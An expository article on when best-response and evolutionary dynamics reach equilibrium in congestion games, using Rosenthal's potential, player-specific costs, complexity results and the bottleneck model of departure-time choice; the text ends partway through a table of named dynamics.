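# When Best-Response and Evolutionary Dynamics Converge in Congestion Games, and Why Departure-Time Choice Can Differ

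## Background: games of congestion and the question of convergence

A congestion game is a model of people who share facilities, such as roads or communication links, that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. Game theorists, economists and transport engineers have studied these games since the 1950s, mostly by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. They have also studied whether people who keep adjusting their choices would ever reach an equilibrium. Theorists can often prove that drivers choosing between routes would, but for commuters choosing when to leave home, most of the published proofs suggest that they would not.

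### Two roads and ten drivers

Suppose ten drivers travel every morning from the same suburb to the same town by one of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus 2 minutes for every car on it. Road B takes 15 minutes plus 1 minute for every car on it. In game theory, the drivers are the players, a player's strategy is the road they pick, and a player's cost is their travel time, which depends on everyone's picks. A better response is a switch to any option that would lower the player's cost, given what the others now do. A best response is a switch to the option with the lowest cost. With two roads these are the same, but a driver with three roads may find an improvement that is not the best one available.

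| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Who gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16 | 22 | a driver on B (would take 18) |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 21 | a driver on B (would take 20) |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | nobody |
| 6 | 4 | 22 | 19 | a driver on A (would take 20) |
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 18 | a driver on A (would take 19) |

The even split is a Nash equilibrium because no driver can shorten their own trip by switching alone. A driver who left A for B would be the sixth car there and would take 21 minutes instead of 20, and a driver who left B for A would take 22.

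Some games have no such state. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, give the example of two players who each show one side of a penny. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The loser would always rather have shown the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In 1973, however, the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games and proved that every one of them has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

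In the general definition, a congestion game has a finite set of resources, such as road segments, and a finite set of players. Each player chooses a bundle of resources, such as the segments that make up a route. If n players use resource e, each of them incurs a cost c(e, n), and a player's total cost is the sum of these costs over their bundle. The definition is restrictive because the cost of using a resource can depend only on how many players use it, not on who they are or how busy other resources are.

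Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, observed that a heavier flow in one direction at an intersection may hardly delay itself but greatly delay crossing traffic. A model that treated the two directions as separate resources would then not meet the definition of a congestion game.

### Atomic players and small players

Each of the ten drivers above is an atomic player, large enough to change the travel times by moving. Because of this effect, the two roads can have different travel times at a Nash equilibrium. If road B took one minute longer, at 16 minutes plus 1 per car, the even split would still be an equilibrium. Road A would take 20 minutes and road B 21, but a driver who moved from B to A would slow A down to 22.

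In a city with a hundred thousand commuters, no single driver has a noticeable effect of this sort, so theorists usually replace the crowd with a continuum of small players, each of negligible weight. The state is then a set of shares or flows that doesn't identify individual drivers. In the lengthened example, read as ten units of divisible traffic, 5⅓ units take road A and both roads take exactly 20⅔ minutes. Boyles and colleagues compare this approximation to an engineer treating a steel beam as continuous material although it consists of atoms. For Beckmann and McGuire, the small player was the ordinary road user, who takes traffic conditions as given. They treated large trucking firms near their terminals, and the armed forces, as exceptions that would need a modified model.

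Traffic researchers arrived at the equilibrium of the game with small players largely on their own. J. G. Wardrop proposed in 1952 that all routes in use between two places take equal time, and that no unused route would be quicker. The transport literature calls this state user equilibrium, and it is the Nash equilibrium of that game.

The choice between atomic and small players is partly a matter of convenience. A continuum of small players allows the analyst to use calculus, while atomic players make it possible to follow one person's switch at a time. Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo (2024) give the latter as their reason for preferring atomic players in *Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models*. They also give each vehicle an adjustable size so that they can compare their results with those for continuous flow.

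### Why existence is not arrival

We have not yet explained how ten drivers would come to split evenly. Suppose all ten start on road A, where the trip takes 30 minutes, and one driver at a time reconsiders. The first to switch to road B has a 16-minute trip. Others follow until five are left on A, after which no one switches.

Suppose instead that all ten drivers reconsider overnight, each using that day's travel times. On the second day everyone takes B, where the trip takes 25 minutes, while a lone driver on A would have needed 12. On the third day everyone is back on A. *Beyond Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Mahmassani, 2003) uses a two-route network to show the same oscillation. The two cases differ only in when drivers switch. The game and its equilibrium are the same, and every switch is a best response to the state the driver has just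 seen.

Drivers who all revise at once can keep swinging from road to road even if they start close to the equilibrium. Suppose six are on A and four on B, so that only one driver is misplaced. All six on A see that they would do better on B, so they all switch, and the next day all ten cars are on B. If the drivers revise one at a time, a single switch restores the equilibrium. Whether an equilibrium is stable therefore depends on the rule by which drivers adjust.

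As early as 1956, Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten remarked in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* that an equilibrium without stability would be "just an extreme state of rare occurrence". *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) quotes this sentence and their distinction between stability "in the small", meaning recovery from slight disturbances, and stability "in the large", meaning that the system reaches equilibrium from any starting point. Later work has kept the distinction but usually calls the two local and global stability. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten also acknowledged that the inquiry was weakest on how road users adjust to changing traffic, which they called, in a passage that Mahmassani reproduces, "one of the big unknowns of road-user behavior".

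The later literature uses sharper definitions. A path of states converges to an equilibrium if its distance from the equilibrium shrinks to zero over time. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if small disturbances stay small, meaning that for any margin around the equilibrium, every path that starts close enough stays within that margin forever. A ball at the bottom of a frictionless bowl is an example, because after a light push it rocks forever but never goes far. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if small disturbances also die out, as they do when the bowl has friction. A ball balanced on top of a dome is also at rest, but the slightest push sends it away. An equilibrium of this kind exists mathematically, but we should not expect to observe it.

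Convergence does not guarantee Lyapunov stability. Suppose a ball can roll only clockwise around a circular track with a single resting place. If the ball is nudged just past that place, it travels all the way round before settling there again. It converges, but a tiny push has sent it far from its resting place, which Lyapunov stability would rule out. The difference would matter to commuters, because such an excursion could mean months of bad commutes.

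Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the definitions then apply to the whole set. Even the ten drivers have 252 equilibria if we distinguish which five take road A. *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) defines stability to mean that a population that starts near one Nash equilibrium stays near some Nash equilibrium, perhaps a different one.

Theorists usually describe adjustment in large populations with evolutionary dynamics, equations for how the share of people using each option changes as people switch. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, derives these equations from individual behaviour. Each person occasionally gets a chance to switch and follows a simple, short-sighted rule called a revision protocol. A differential equation approximates the population's behaviour well over any finite span of time.

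### The time of day and the sequence of days

Models of commuting involve two kinds of time, and "dynamic" can refer to either. The first is clock time within a day, as when a commuter leaves at 7:40, joins a queue and arrives at 8:05. The second is the sequence of days over which the commuter revises that choice, for example by leaving at 7:30 on Tuesday because leaving at 7:40 on Monday went badly. Boyce and colleagues describe a "doubly" dynamic system, in which people's choices for a day produce that day's traffic, and people base their next choices on their experience of it. Jin (2018), in *Stable day-to-day dynamics for departure time choice*, writes every flow as a function of both the day r and the time of day t.

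Stability concerns how traffic changes from one day to the next. A queue that forms at seven and clears by nine changes throughout the morning, but if the same queue forms again tomorrow, the day-to-day process is at rest. A whole schedule of departures can change between days, whereas in the two-road example only a single number could change, the count of cars on road A.

The standard model of departure times is the bottleneck model, which the economist William Vickrey published in 1969. Every commuter must pass one point, such as a bridge, that lets through only so many cars per minute. They all want to arrive at work at the same moment, but the bridge makes this impossible. Each commuter picks a departure time to minimize a weighted sum of minutes spent in the queue, minutes early and minutes late, with weights 1, beta and gamma. When all commuters are alike, the equilibrium is a pattern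 of departures in which this sum is the same for everyone, and those who arrive closest to the desired time wait longest in the queue.

### The puzzle

Much research relies on that equilibrium. Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, cite a review that counted 232 journal publications building on Vickrey's model over fifty years. Comparatively few of these studies examine whether commuters would reach the equilibrium, and most of those find that the departure pattern does not settle under many natural rules of day-to-day adjustment. Bar-Gera and colleagues contrast these findings with the classical game-theory results that best-response dynamics converge in congestion games, and with observations that traffic is fairly regular from day to day after allowing for weekday, season and incidents.

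Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, proved global asymptotic stability for the Nash equilibria of a large class of games under a wide range of evolutionary dynamics. In these games, when people switch options, the option they join improves no more than the one they leave. ("Stable" in the title refers to this property of the game's costs, not to the stability of an equilibrium.) Congestion on parallel roads has this property, and one might have expected congestion at a bridge to have it too.

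Jin had already described an "apparent discrepancy between theory and reality" in 2018, and argued that a stable adjustment rule might still exist because earlier authors had tested only a finite number of rules. Satsukawa and colleagues ask which differences in behaviour separate the rules that converge from those that don't. Bar-Gera and colleagues suggest that the problem may lie in a simplifying assumption of the bottleneck model, and they examine the assumption that all commuters are alike.

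The theorems and the observations can all be true together. The departure-time game may not meet the conditions of the convergence theorems, and commuters may not follow the adjustment rules that the instability theorems cover. Regular traffic need not be in equilibrium either, since people may keep to a departure time out of habit or because the office opens at nine. In a passage that Boyce and colleagues also quote, Beckmann and his co-authors allowed that equilibrium might hold only for delays averaged over time, with fluctuations around the average.

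Several kinds of evidence bear on the puzzle. Proofs of convergence and of instability can identify the condition that departure-time choice violates. Some researchers have constructed adjustment rules that do reach the equilibrium, but the value of these results depends largely on whether a commuter could plausibly follow the rules. Simulations cover cases too complicated for proof, but their results are established only for the parameters tried. None of this work can show how people actually revise their plans. To study that, researchers have asked volunteers to choose departure times repeatedly in a simulated commute, as Mahmassani and co-workers did from the mid-1980s, and have compared traffic records from one day to the next. The experiments show individual switching, though under artificial conditions, while road counts come from real commuters but can hide many daily changes in departure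 time behind a steady total.

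## Proofs for finitely many players

The ten drivers in the two-road example settled at an even split when they reconsidered one at a time. Drivers who move this way settle in every congestion game with finitely many players, on any network and in any order, because each improving switch lowers the same function of all the drivers' choices. Rosenthal (1973) used this function in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* to prove that an equilibrium always exists, and later authors have used it to study how players reach equilibrium and how long they take.

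### Rosenthal's potential

Let d_r(k) be the cost to each user of resource r when k players use it, and let n_r be the number of players who use it in the current state. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ = the sum, over all resources r, of d_r(1) + d_r(2) + ... + d_r(n_r).

The potential is the total cost the players would incur if they arrived one at a time and each incurred only the cost they met on arrival. The order of arrival does not change this total, because a resource with three users, for example, always contributes d_r(1) + d_r(2) + d_r(3).

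Now suppose that one player switches from bundle S to bundle T while everyone else stays put. A resource in both bundles keeps the same number of users, so its part of the sum does not change. A resource that the player leaves goes from n_r users to n_r − 1. Its part of the sum loses the last term, d_r(n_r), which is exactly what the player was paying there. A resource that the player joins adds the term d_r(n_r + 1), which is exactly what the player now pays there. So

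change in Φ = (sum of d_r(n_r + 1) over resources joined) − (sum of d_r(n_r) over resources left) = the player's new cost − the player's old cost.

Take four drivers and two roads. With k users, road A costs 2k and road B costs k + 2.

| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Cost on A | Cost on B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 15 |
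| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 6 | 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18 |

If all four drivers start on A, the first to switch lowers their cost from 8 to 3, and the potential also falls by 5, from 20 to 15. The second lowers their cost from 6 to 4, and the potential falls to 13. A third driver who left A would raise their cost from 4 to 5, so the switching stops with two drivers on each. If all four start on B, the potential falls from 18 to 14 and then to 13, and the switching stops at the same split.

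The potential is different from the drivers' total travel time, which can rise when the potential falls. In the ten-driver example, with four drivers on road A and six on road B, the total is 198 minutes. A driver who moves from B to A saves one minute, so the potential falls by one. But the total rises to 200, because the move adds two minutes for each of the four drivers already on A and saves only one minute for each of the five left on B. Players who keep making moves that lower the potential therefore reach an equilibrium, but it may not minimize total travel time.

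### Why improving moves must end

Finitely many players with finitely many options can be in only finitely many states. Every improving switch lowers the potential, so the players never return to a state they have left, and they eventually run out of improving switches. A state with no improving switches is, by definition, a Nash equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, in *Potential Games* (1996), called this the finite improvement property, meaning that every sequence of switches in which one player at a time lowers their own cost ends. The property covers better responses as well as best responses and holds for any order of moves, though the order can still affect which equilibrium the players reach and how long they take.

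Monderer and Shapley defined an exact potential as a function of the state that, when one player switches strategy, changes by the same amount as that player's cost. They proved that, up to relabelling, the finite games with an exact potential are exactly the congestion games. Rosenthal had already proved that every congestion game has an exact potential. The proof of the converse splits each player's cost into the potential, which is the same for everyone, and a remainder. When a player switches strategy, their cost and the potential change by the same amount, so their remainder depends only on what the others do.

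The proof reproduces the common part by creating one resource for each possible state of the game. A player who picks an option uses every resource whose state has that player choosing that option. Each resource's cost to a user is the potential of its state if all players use it, and zero otherwise. In any state, the only resource that all players use is the one for that state, so each player's total cost equals the state's potential. A similar set of resources reproduces the remainders.

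Unlike roads, some of these resources cost each user less as more people use them. The definition allows this, and Rosenthal's proof does not assume that crowding raises costs. For example, Feldman, Snappir and Tamir (2020), in *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics*, study congestion games in which the users of a network link split its fixed cost equally.

Convergence does not require an exact potential. An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as the mover's cost, by any amount. Suppose the four drivers measure their costs in money, and one of them values a minute at twice what the others do. When that driver switches, their cost changes by twice the change in Φ, but the sign is the same, so the convergence proof still holds. A generalised ordinal potential only has to fall whenever the mover gains.

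Every finite game with the finite improvement property has a generalised ordinal potential. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, gives a short argument that counts the states from which improving moves can lead to the current one. Each improving move raises this count and lowers its negative, so the count is a generalised ordinal potential.

Monderer and Shapley also found a test for an exact potential that does not require guessing the function. The test considers two players with two options each and holds everyone else fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, then the second does. The game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' cost changes add up to zero around every such loop. This means that each player's switch must change the other's gain from switching by the same amount. The penny-matching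 game fails the test because, in one direction round the loop, every mover turns a loss into a win. A similar condition, externality symmetry, applies in large populations. It requires users of option i to affect the cost of option j exactly as much as users of j affect the cost of i.

### What the argument assumes

The players have to move one at a time. If all four drivers switch together from A to B and back, as the ten drivers did when they all reconsidered overnight, the potential goes from 20 to 18 and back to 20.

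The proofs also need a finite set of options. If a commuter can leave at any instant between seven and nine, improving moves can go on forever, each smaller than the last, and converge to a state that is not an equilibrium. For example, a single player who wants the smallest number between 0 and 1 could move from 1 to 3/4, then to 5/8, then to 9/16 and so on. Every move is an improvement, but the player never gets below 1/2, and the best choice is 0. One remedy is to assume that players ignore improvements smaller than some positive amount ε. Every move then lowers the potential by at least ε, so the number of moves cannot exceed the range of the potential divided by ε. The players stop where nobody can improve by ε or more, which may not be an exact equilibrium.

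Finally, all users of a resource must have the same cost for using it, as the definition of a congestion game requires. When a player leaves a resource with five users, the sum loses the term d_r(5), which matches the drop in the player's cost only if that player's cost was d_r(5), like everyone else's. The proof can allow for some personal differences. If one driver dislikes bridges and counts every crossing as five extra minutes, we can add five minutes to Φ whenever that driver is on the bridge. Other players' switches don't change this term, so the enlarged sum is still an exact potential. Differences in how players react to crowding are more of a problem.

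### Players with different costs or different sizes

Milchtaich studied games in which each player picks a single resource and has their own cost function for it. Crowding never lowers the cost, but it may raise it more for some players than for others. He had animals in mind as well as traffic. In an experiment Manfred Milinski published in 1979, six sticklebacks fed at both ends of a tank divided themselves, on average, in the ratio of the two food supplies, so no fish could eat more by changing ends. Milchtaich asked whether such an equilibrium would always exist if individuals had different tastes, and whether they would reach it.

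With tastes of this kind, even best responses can cycle. The following example has the same preference pattern as Milchtaich's but simpler numbers. Ana, Ben and Cai choose among three roads. Each has a favourite road and a second choice, and never takes the remaining one. Ana's favourite is road 3 and her second choice is road 2. Ben's are roads 1 and 3, and Cai's are roads 2 and 1. Each rates having the favourite alone as 1, having the second choice alone as 2, sharing the second choice as 3, and sharing the favourite as 4, where lower is better.

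| Roads of Ana, Ben, Cai | Who moves | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | Ana to road 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1 | Ben to road 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 1 | Cai to road 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 2 | Ana to road 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 2 | Ben to road 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 2 | Cai to road 1 | 4 | 3 |

All six moves are best responses, and after the sixth the three players are back on roads 2, 1 and 1. A potential would have to fall with every move and still return to its starting value, which is impossible, so this game has no potential, not even an ordinal one. It still has two equilibria, one where each player is alone on their favourite road and one where each is alone on their second choice.

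A cycle like this needs at least three roads. Milchtaich proved that with only two, the finite improvement property holds whatever the players' tastes. Suppose there were a cycle. When road 2 is at its busiest, the driver who has just arrived there left road 1 because even a road 2 this crowded was better. For the rest of the cycle, road 2 is never busier and road 1 is never emptier, so this driver never switches back. But a cycle must return every driver to their starting road, so there can be no cycle. With only two players, a sequence of best responses always ends, but a sequence of moves that are merely improvements can cycle.

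The form of the cost functions can also rule out cycles. *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Röglin, 2018) cites a proof by Gairing, Monien and Tiemann that a potential exists if each player's cost is a personal constant times the number of users. This is plausible because the logarithm of such a cost is a fixed personal term plus a term that is the same for everyone, as with the driver who dislikes bridges.

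Milchtaich proved that every game in which each player picks a single resource, such as one road, has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Ackermann and Röglin cite his later finding that such an equilibrium is not guaranteed when players with personal cost functions choose paths through a network.

Players can also differ in size. A lorry may slow a road as much as three cars do, so cost depends on the players' total weight rather than their number. Milchtaich found that improving moves still come to an end if each player picks a single resource and all have the same cost functions. They also end if there are only two resources. But with three players of weights 1, 2 and 3 and personal cost functions, there may be no equilibrium. In his example, each player has two useful options, left and right. The first player does best by taking the opposite side to the third, the second by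 taking the opposite side to the first, and the third by taking the opposite side to the second. With only two sides, these preferences cannot all be met at once, so someone always wants to move. The example depends on the personal cost functions as well as the weights. Feldman and colleagues cite a network game with weighted players, in which users share the cost of links, that also has no equilibrium in fixed choices.

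### Weakly acyclic games

In the game of Ana, Ben and Cai, each of the six states in the cycle has two players who could gain by switching roads, one whose move continues the cycle and one whose move leads straight to an equilibrium. For instance, when Ana is on road 3 and the other two are on road 1, Ben can continue the cycle by joining Ana, but Cai can instead take the empty road 2, after which nobody would gain by moving. If a coin flip decides which of the two moves each time, the chance of completing a full lap is 1 in 64, and the players need two moves on average to reach an equilibrium.

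A game is weakly acyclic if from every state some sequence of improving switches leads to an equilibrium, even though other sequences may cycle. Milchtaich proved that all his unweighted games are weakly acyclic, and that from every state some sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium in at most r·n(n + 1)/2 moves for n players and r resources.

His proof adds the players one at a time. Suppose none of the drivers so far wants to switch roads, and a newcomer takes the road that is best for them. That road now has one extra car, so one of its drivers may prefer to leave. That driver moves to their own best road, which then has one extra car, and so on. When a driver joins a road, it has as many cars as it will have at any point in the chain, and every other road has as few as it will have. A driver who has moved therefore has no reason to move again, and the chain stops after at most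 n moves. A second, longer argument deals with the fact that the newcomer was already on some road.

Players moving in random order will eventually follow such a sequence. Suppose that every state is within L moves of an equilibrium and that every player who wants to switch has at least a probability ε of moving next. Then the players reach an equilibrium within any L moves with probability at least ε^L. The probability that they have not reached one after m runs of L moves is at most (1 − ε^L)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. Convergence is therefore certain in the long run, but the bound on how long it takes can be very weak. With L = 10 and ε = 1/5, ε^L is about one in ten million.

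According to *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a weak potential, a function that improves along some sequence of improving moves from each state but not necessarily along all of them. Equivalently, some rule about who may make which move would prevent cycles. This distinction matters for commuting because Satsukawa and colleagues proved that a departure-time game with atomic vehicles is weakly acyclic.

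Recent work on random games suggests that weak acyclicity is common and that the finite improvement property is rare. The usual tool is the best-response graph, which has a point for every state and an arrow for every best response that makes the mover better off. Equilibria are the points with no arrow leading out. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) call a game connected if a path of arrows leads from every state that is not an equilibrium to every equilibrium, a stronger condition than weak acyclicity.

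The results cover all games with n players and k options each, without ties, that have at least one equilibrium in fixed choices. As n grows, the share of these games that are connected tends to 1, whatever k is. With n fixed at three or more and k growing, a small share remains unconnected, about 1.3 per cent for three players and 0.002 per cent for four. With two players and many options, however, hardly any games are even weakly acyclic under best responses. The share of games without any best-response cycle tends to 0 as n or k grows.

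Johnston and colleagues then apply an older result about best response with inertia, in which each player has some chance of keeping their current choice even when a better one exists. This rule reaches an equilibrium with certainty in every weakly acyclic game, even if several players move at once. It therefore works in nearly all games with many players that have an equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had proved earlier that no rule based only on a player's own preferences and the last state works in every such game.

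Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) count the best-response cycles in two-player games with random payoffs in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. If the players have n options each and their payoffs are unrelated, the expected number of cycles grows only like half the logarithm of n, but the longest cycle has length of order √n. If the two players always receive the same payoff, so that the payoff is a potential, the only cycles are the equilibria, and their expected number is n²/(2n − 1), or about 50 for n = 100.

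Traffic games are not drawn at random, so these results are only weak evidence about any particular road network. They do suggest that the lack of a potential is not enough to conclude that players never settle.

### How many moves it takes

The potential Φ gives a first bound on the number of moves. Suppose all costs are whole numbers between 0 and D. Each improving switch lowers Φ by at least 1, and with n players and m resources Φ cannot exceed m·n·D, so the players stop within m·n·D moves. For 100 drivers, 20 road segments and costs of at most 60 whole minutes, the bound is 120,000 moves, or 1,200 per driver. The bound is of little use when D is extremely large, as it can be when costs are very large or very finely graded.

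If every player picks just one resource, there is a better bound that does not depend on the size of the costs. Ackermann and Röglin explain the argument, which is due to Samuel Ieong and co-authors. A driver comparing two roads only needs to know which has the lower cost, not by how much. We can list all possible costs of all resources in order and replace each cost by its place in the list. The list has at most n·m entries, and the potential has one term per player, so the new potential is at most n²m. The players reach an equilibrium within that many best responses, whatever order they move in. The bound is 32 for the four drivers on two roads, who needed only two moves.

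This trick fails for routes, because a route's cost is a sum, and adding the places in the list need not put two routes in the same order as adding their costs. In 2008, Ackermann, Röglin and Berthold Vöcking proved a polynomial bound, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of players and resources, for games in which each player's bundles are the bases of a matroid. All the bases of a matroid have the same size, and a player can get from one to a better one by exchanging one resource at a time for a lower-cost one. For example, a customer who needs any three of ten servers can switch one server at a time. Each exchange involves comparing only two costs, so ranking them works again. They also proved that this is the most general condition on the bundles that guarantees polynomial time. Routes rarely meet it, because a driver who replaces one segment of a route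 usually no longer has a connected route.

Without such a condition, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of players and resources. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004, without relying on any conjecture, that some congestion games have starting states from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. This does not contradict the bound m·n·D, since such long sequences are possible only if the costs are enormous compared with the smallest saving that makes a player move, which is not the case for commuters who count in whole minutes.

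The order of moves can greatly affect how many moves players need to settle. Feldman and colleagues summarise earlier results for n jobs of different lengths that choose among identical machines. A job's cost is the total length of the jobs on its machine. The jobs settle within n moves if the longest job that can lower its cost by moving always goes first, but they can take exponentially many if the shortest such job does. In a random order, they need at most about n² moves on average.

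Feldman and colleagues study how the order of moves affects the quality of the final equilibrium. In their link-sharing games, when all players have the same start and destination, always picking the player with the cheapest best-response path leads to the best equilibrium reachable from the players' initial paths, whereas always picking the player with the highest cost can lead to one that is n times as expensive.

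Players with personal cost functions may cycle, so the natural quantity to study is the average number of moves when the order is random. Ackermann and Röglin analyse games in which each player chooses between only two resources. Such a game can be drawn with resources as points and players as lines between them. If the drawing is a tree, the players cannot cycle and stop within 2n² moves, where n is the number of resources.

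If the drawing is a ring, best responses can cycle, but when players move in random order, they stop after a number of moves of order n². Ana, Ben and Cai form such a ring. In a longer ring of players with the same kind of tastes, suppose a block of k neighbours are on their favourites and the other n − k are on their second choices. Exactly two players then want to move. One would lengthen the block by one and the other would shorten it by one, and each is equally likely to move next. This continues until the block's length reaches 0 or n, which takes k(n − k) moves on average, or 2,500 for 100 players when k = 50. For general games with personal cost functions, Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that the average can exceed every polynomial. They support this with simulations but have no proof.

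### How hard equilibria are to find

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar also asked whether a computer could find an equilibrium quickly by some other method, and proved that this problem is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution that no small change can improve, where a computer can quickly find an improving change or confirm that none exists. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P differs from NP. The result that sequences can be exponentially long is proven and does not depend on this conjecture.

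Fabrikant and co-authors showed that when all drivers have the same origin and destination, a standard minimum-cost flow algorithm finds the state with the lowest potential in polynomial time. A traffic planner could run this algorithm, but it does not describe how drivers behave, so it is not evidence that they would reach that state quickly.

Players can sometimes reach an approximate equilibrium much sooner than an exact one. Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair considered players who all have the same options and who switch only if they can cut their cost by at least a fraction ε. They also assumed that one extra user never multiplies a resource's cost by more than a fixed factor. Under these conditions, the players stop after a number of moves polynomial in n and 1/ε, even in games where an exact equilibrium is exponentially many moves away.

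The reason is that every player could copy any other player's move at not much greater cost. So if the player with the most to gain always moves next, that player's cost is a sizable share of the total, and each move lowers the potential by at least a fixed percentage. Chien and Sinclair proved that other orders also work, as long as no player waits indefinitely for a turn.

Chien and Sinclair's theorem assumes that players have the same options, so as it stands it does not cover commuters in a real city, who have many different origins and destinations. This assumption is important. Alexander Skopalik and Vöcking proved in 2008 that for general congestion games, even finding a state where nobody can cut their cost by some large factor, such as 100, is PLS-complete. Feldman and colleagues cite a more favourable result for costs that grow linearly with the number of users, where an algorithm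 can find a polynomially long sequence of best responses that ends at an approximate equilibrium, but somebody has to choose who moves.

Fast convergence can also mean that the players got stuck early. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) studies perfect equilibria, which remain sensible when every player may make a small mistake. For potential games in a standard compact form, finding a perfect equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice is PLS-complete, as is finding an ordinary one. But either kind can take exponentially more best-response moves to reach than the other.

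In one construction, groups of three players vote on which side of a partition a point should go, with a small reward for being unanimous. The groups soon become unanimous, and then no single vote can change the result, so players stop changing their votes even if the partition is poor. Players who allow for the chance that another member of their group may make a mistake treat their own vote as possibly decisive, so they keep improving the partition, which can take exponentially many moves.

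Another construction adds two players who can secure a large reward for everybody, but only if both change their choice. Neither gains by changing alone, so ordinary players may make exponentially many moves in the rest of the game. If each of the two allows for a mistake by the other, both change at once and the whole group soon settles.

In a mixed equilibrium, each player picks options with fixed probabilities, and nobody can lower their average cost by changing theirs. Every equilibrium in fixed choices is also a mixed equilibrium, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding one in fixed choices, and might be easier. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020), by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein, proves that finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for CLS (continuous local search), the class of problems that are in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD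 captures the difficulty of finding equilibria in general games.

Their construction used resources that do not form a road network. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (September 2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete even when players choose paths through a common network and the cost of each link is a constant times its number of users. The belief that CLS contains hard problems is also unproved. The evidence for it consists of lower bounds for methods that can only query a function without seeing how it works, and arguments that rest on cryptographic assumptions.

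These hardness results concern exact equilibria or extremely precise approximations. Some learning rules have polynomial bounds for a fixed, modest precision. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) gives such a rule for drivers who observe only the costs of the road segments they used that day. If everyone follows it, they come within ε of a mixed equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows like n^6.5·m^7/ε^5 for n players and m resources. With ten of each and ε = 0.1, this expression exceeds 10^18, so the polynomial bound doesn't show that convergence is fast. The bound also applies to most of the rounds taken together, not to the last one. Panageas and colleagues knew of no comparable rate for the final state of any such process in congestion games unless the players start close to an equilibrium.

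## Proofs for large populations: evolutionary dynamics

Rosenthal's proof considers one switch at a time, so it does not apply directly when each player is too small for a single switch to change anything. The potential argument still carries over almost unchanged to evolutionary dynamics. Some games without a potential also have convergence proofs, but these depend more on how people revise their choices.

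### From individual revisions to an equation

Suppose a total amount m of traffic is divided among n options. A population state x = (x_1, ..., x_n) lists the amount on each option, and C_i(x) is the cost of option i in that state. A revision protocol gives the rate ρ_ij at which users of option i switch to option j. This rate may depend on the current costs and on the current state. In a short time dt, a fraction ρ_ij·dt of the users of i move to j, so the traffic on option i changes at the rate

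dx_i/dt = (sum over j of x_j·ρ_ji) − x_i·(sum over j of ρ_ij).

The first term is the inflow from other options and the second is the outflow. Sandholm points out that the assumptions of occasional revision and short-sighted revision are consistent, because forecasting is worth little effort when everyone else changes slowly.

Real commuters revise their choices individually and partly at random. To connect this behaviour to the equation, suppose each of N commuters has an alarm clock that rings at random times. When it rings, the commuter switches with probabilities set by the protocol. If 1,000 of 100,000 commuters reconsider in a short interval, and each has a 30 per cent chance of switching, about 300 will switch, give or take 15. That random variation is only about 0.015 per cent of the population.

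Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that, for any fixed span of time and any margin, the probability that the random process stays within that margin of the equation's solution throughout the span approaches 1 as N grows. The theorem requires the right-hand side of the equation to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes the flows at most in proportion. The result does not extend to an infinite span, because if every switch always has some positive probability, the random process keeps returning to every possible state, even when the solution of the equation settles down.

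### The named dynamics

Most of the literature uses a few protocols. In the table, C̄ is the average cost across the population, and [a]+ equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Dynamic | What a revising commuter does | dx_i/dt |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Looks at a randomly chosen commuter and, if that person's cost is lower, copies them with a probability proportional to the saving | x_i·(C̄ − C_i) |
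| Best response | Switches to a cheapest option | m·b_i − x_i, where b_i is the share of revisers who choose i |
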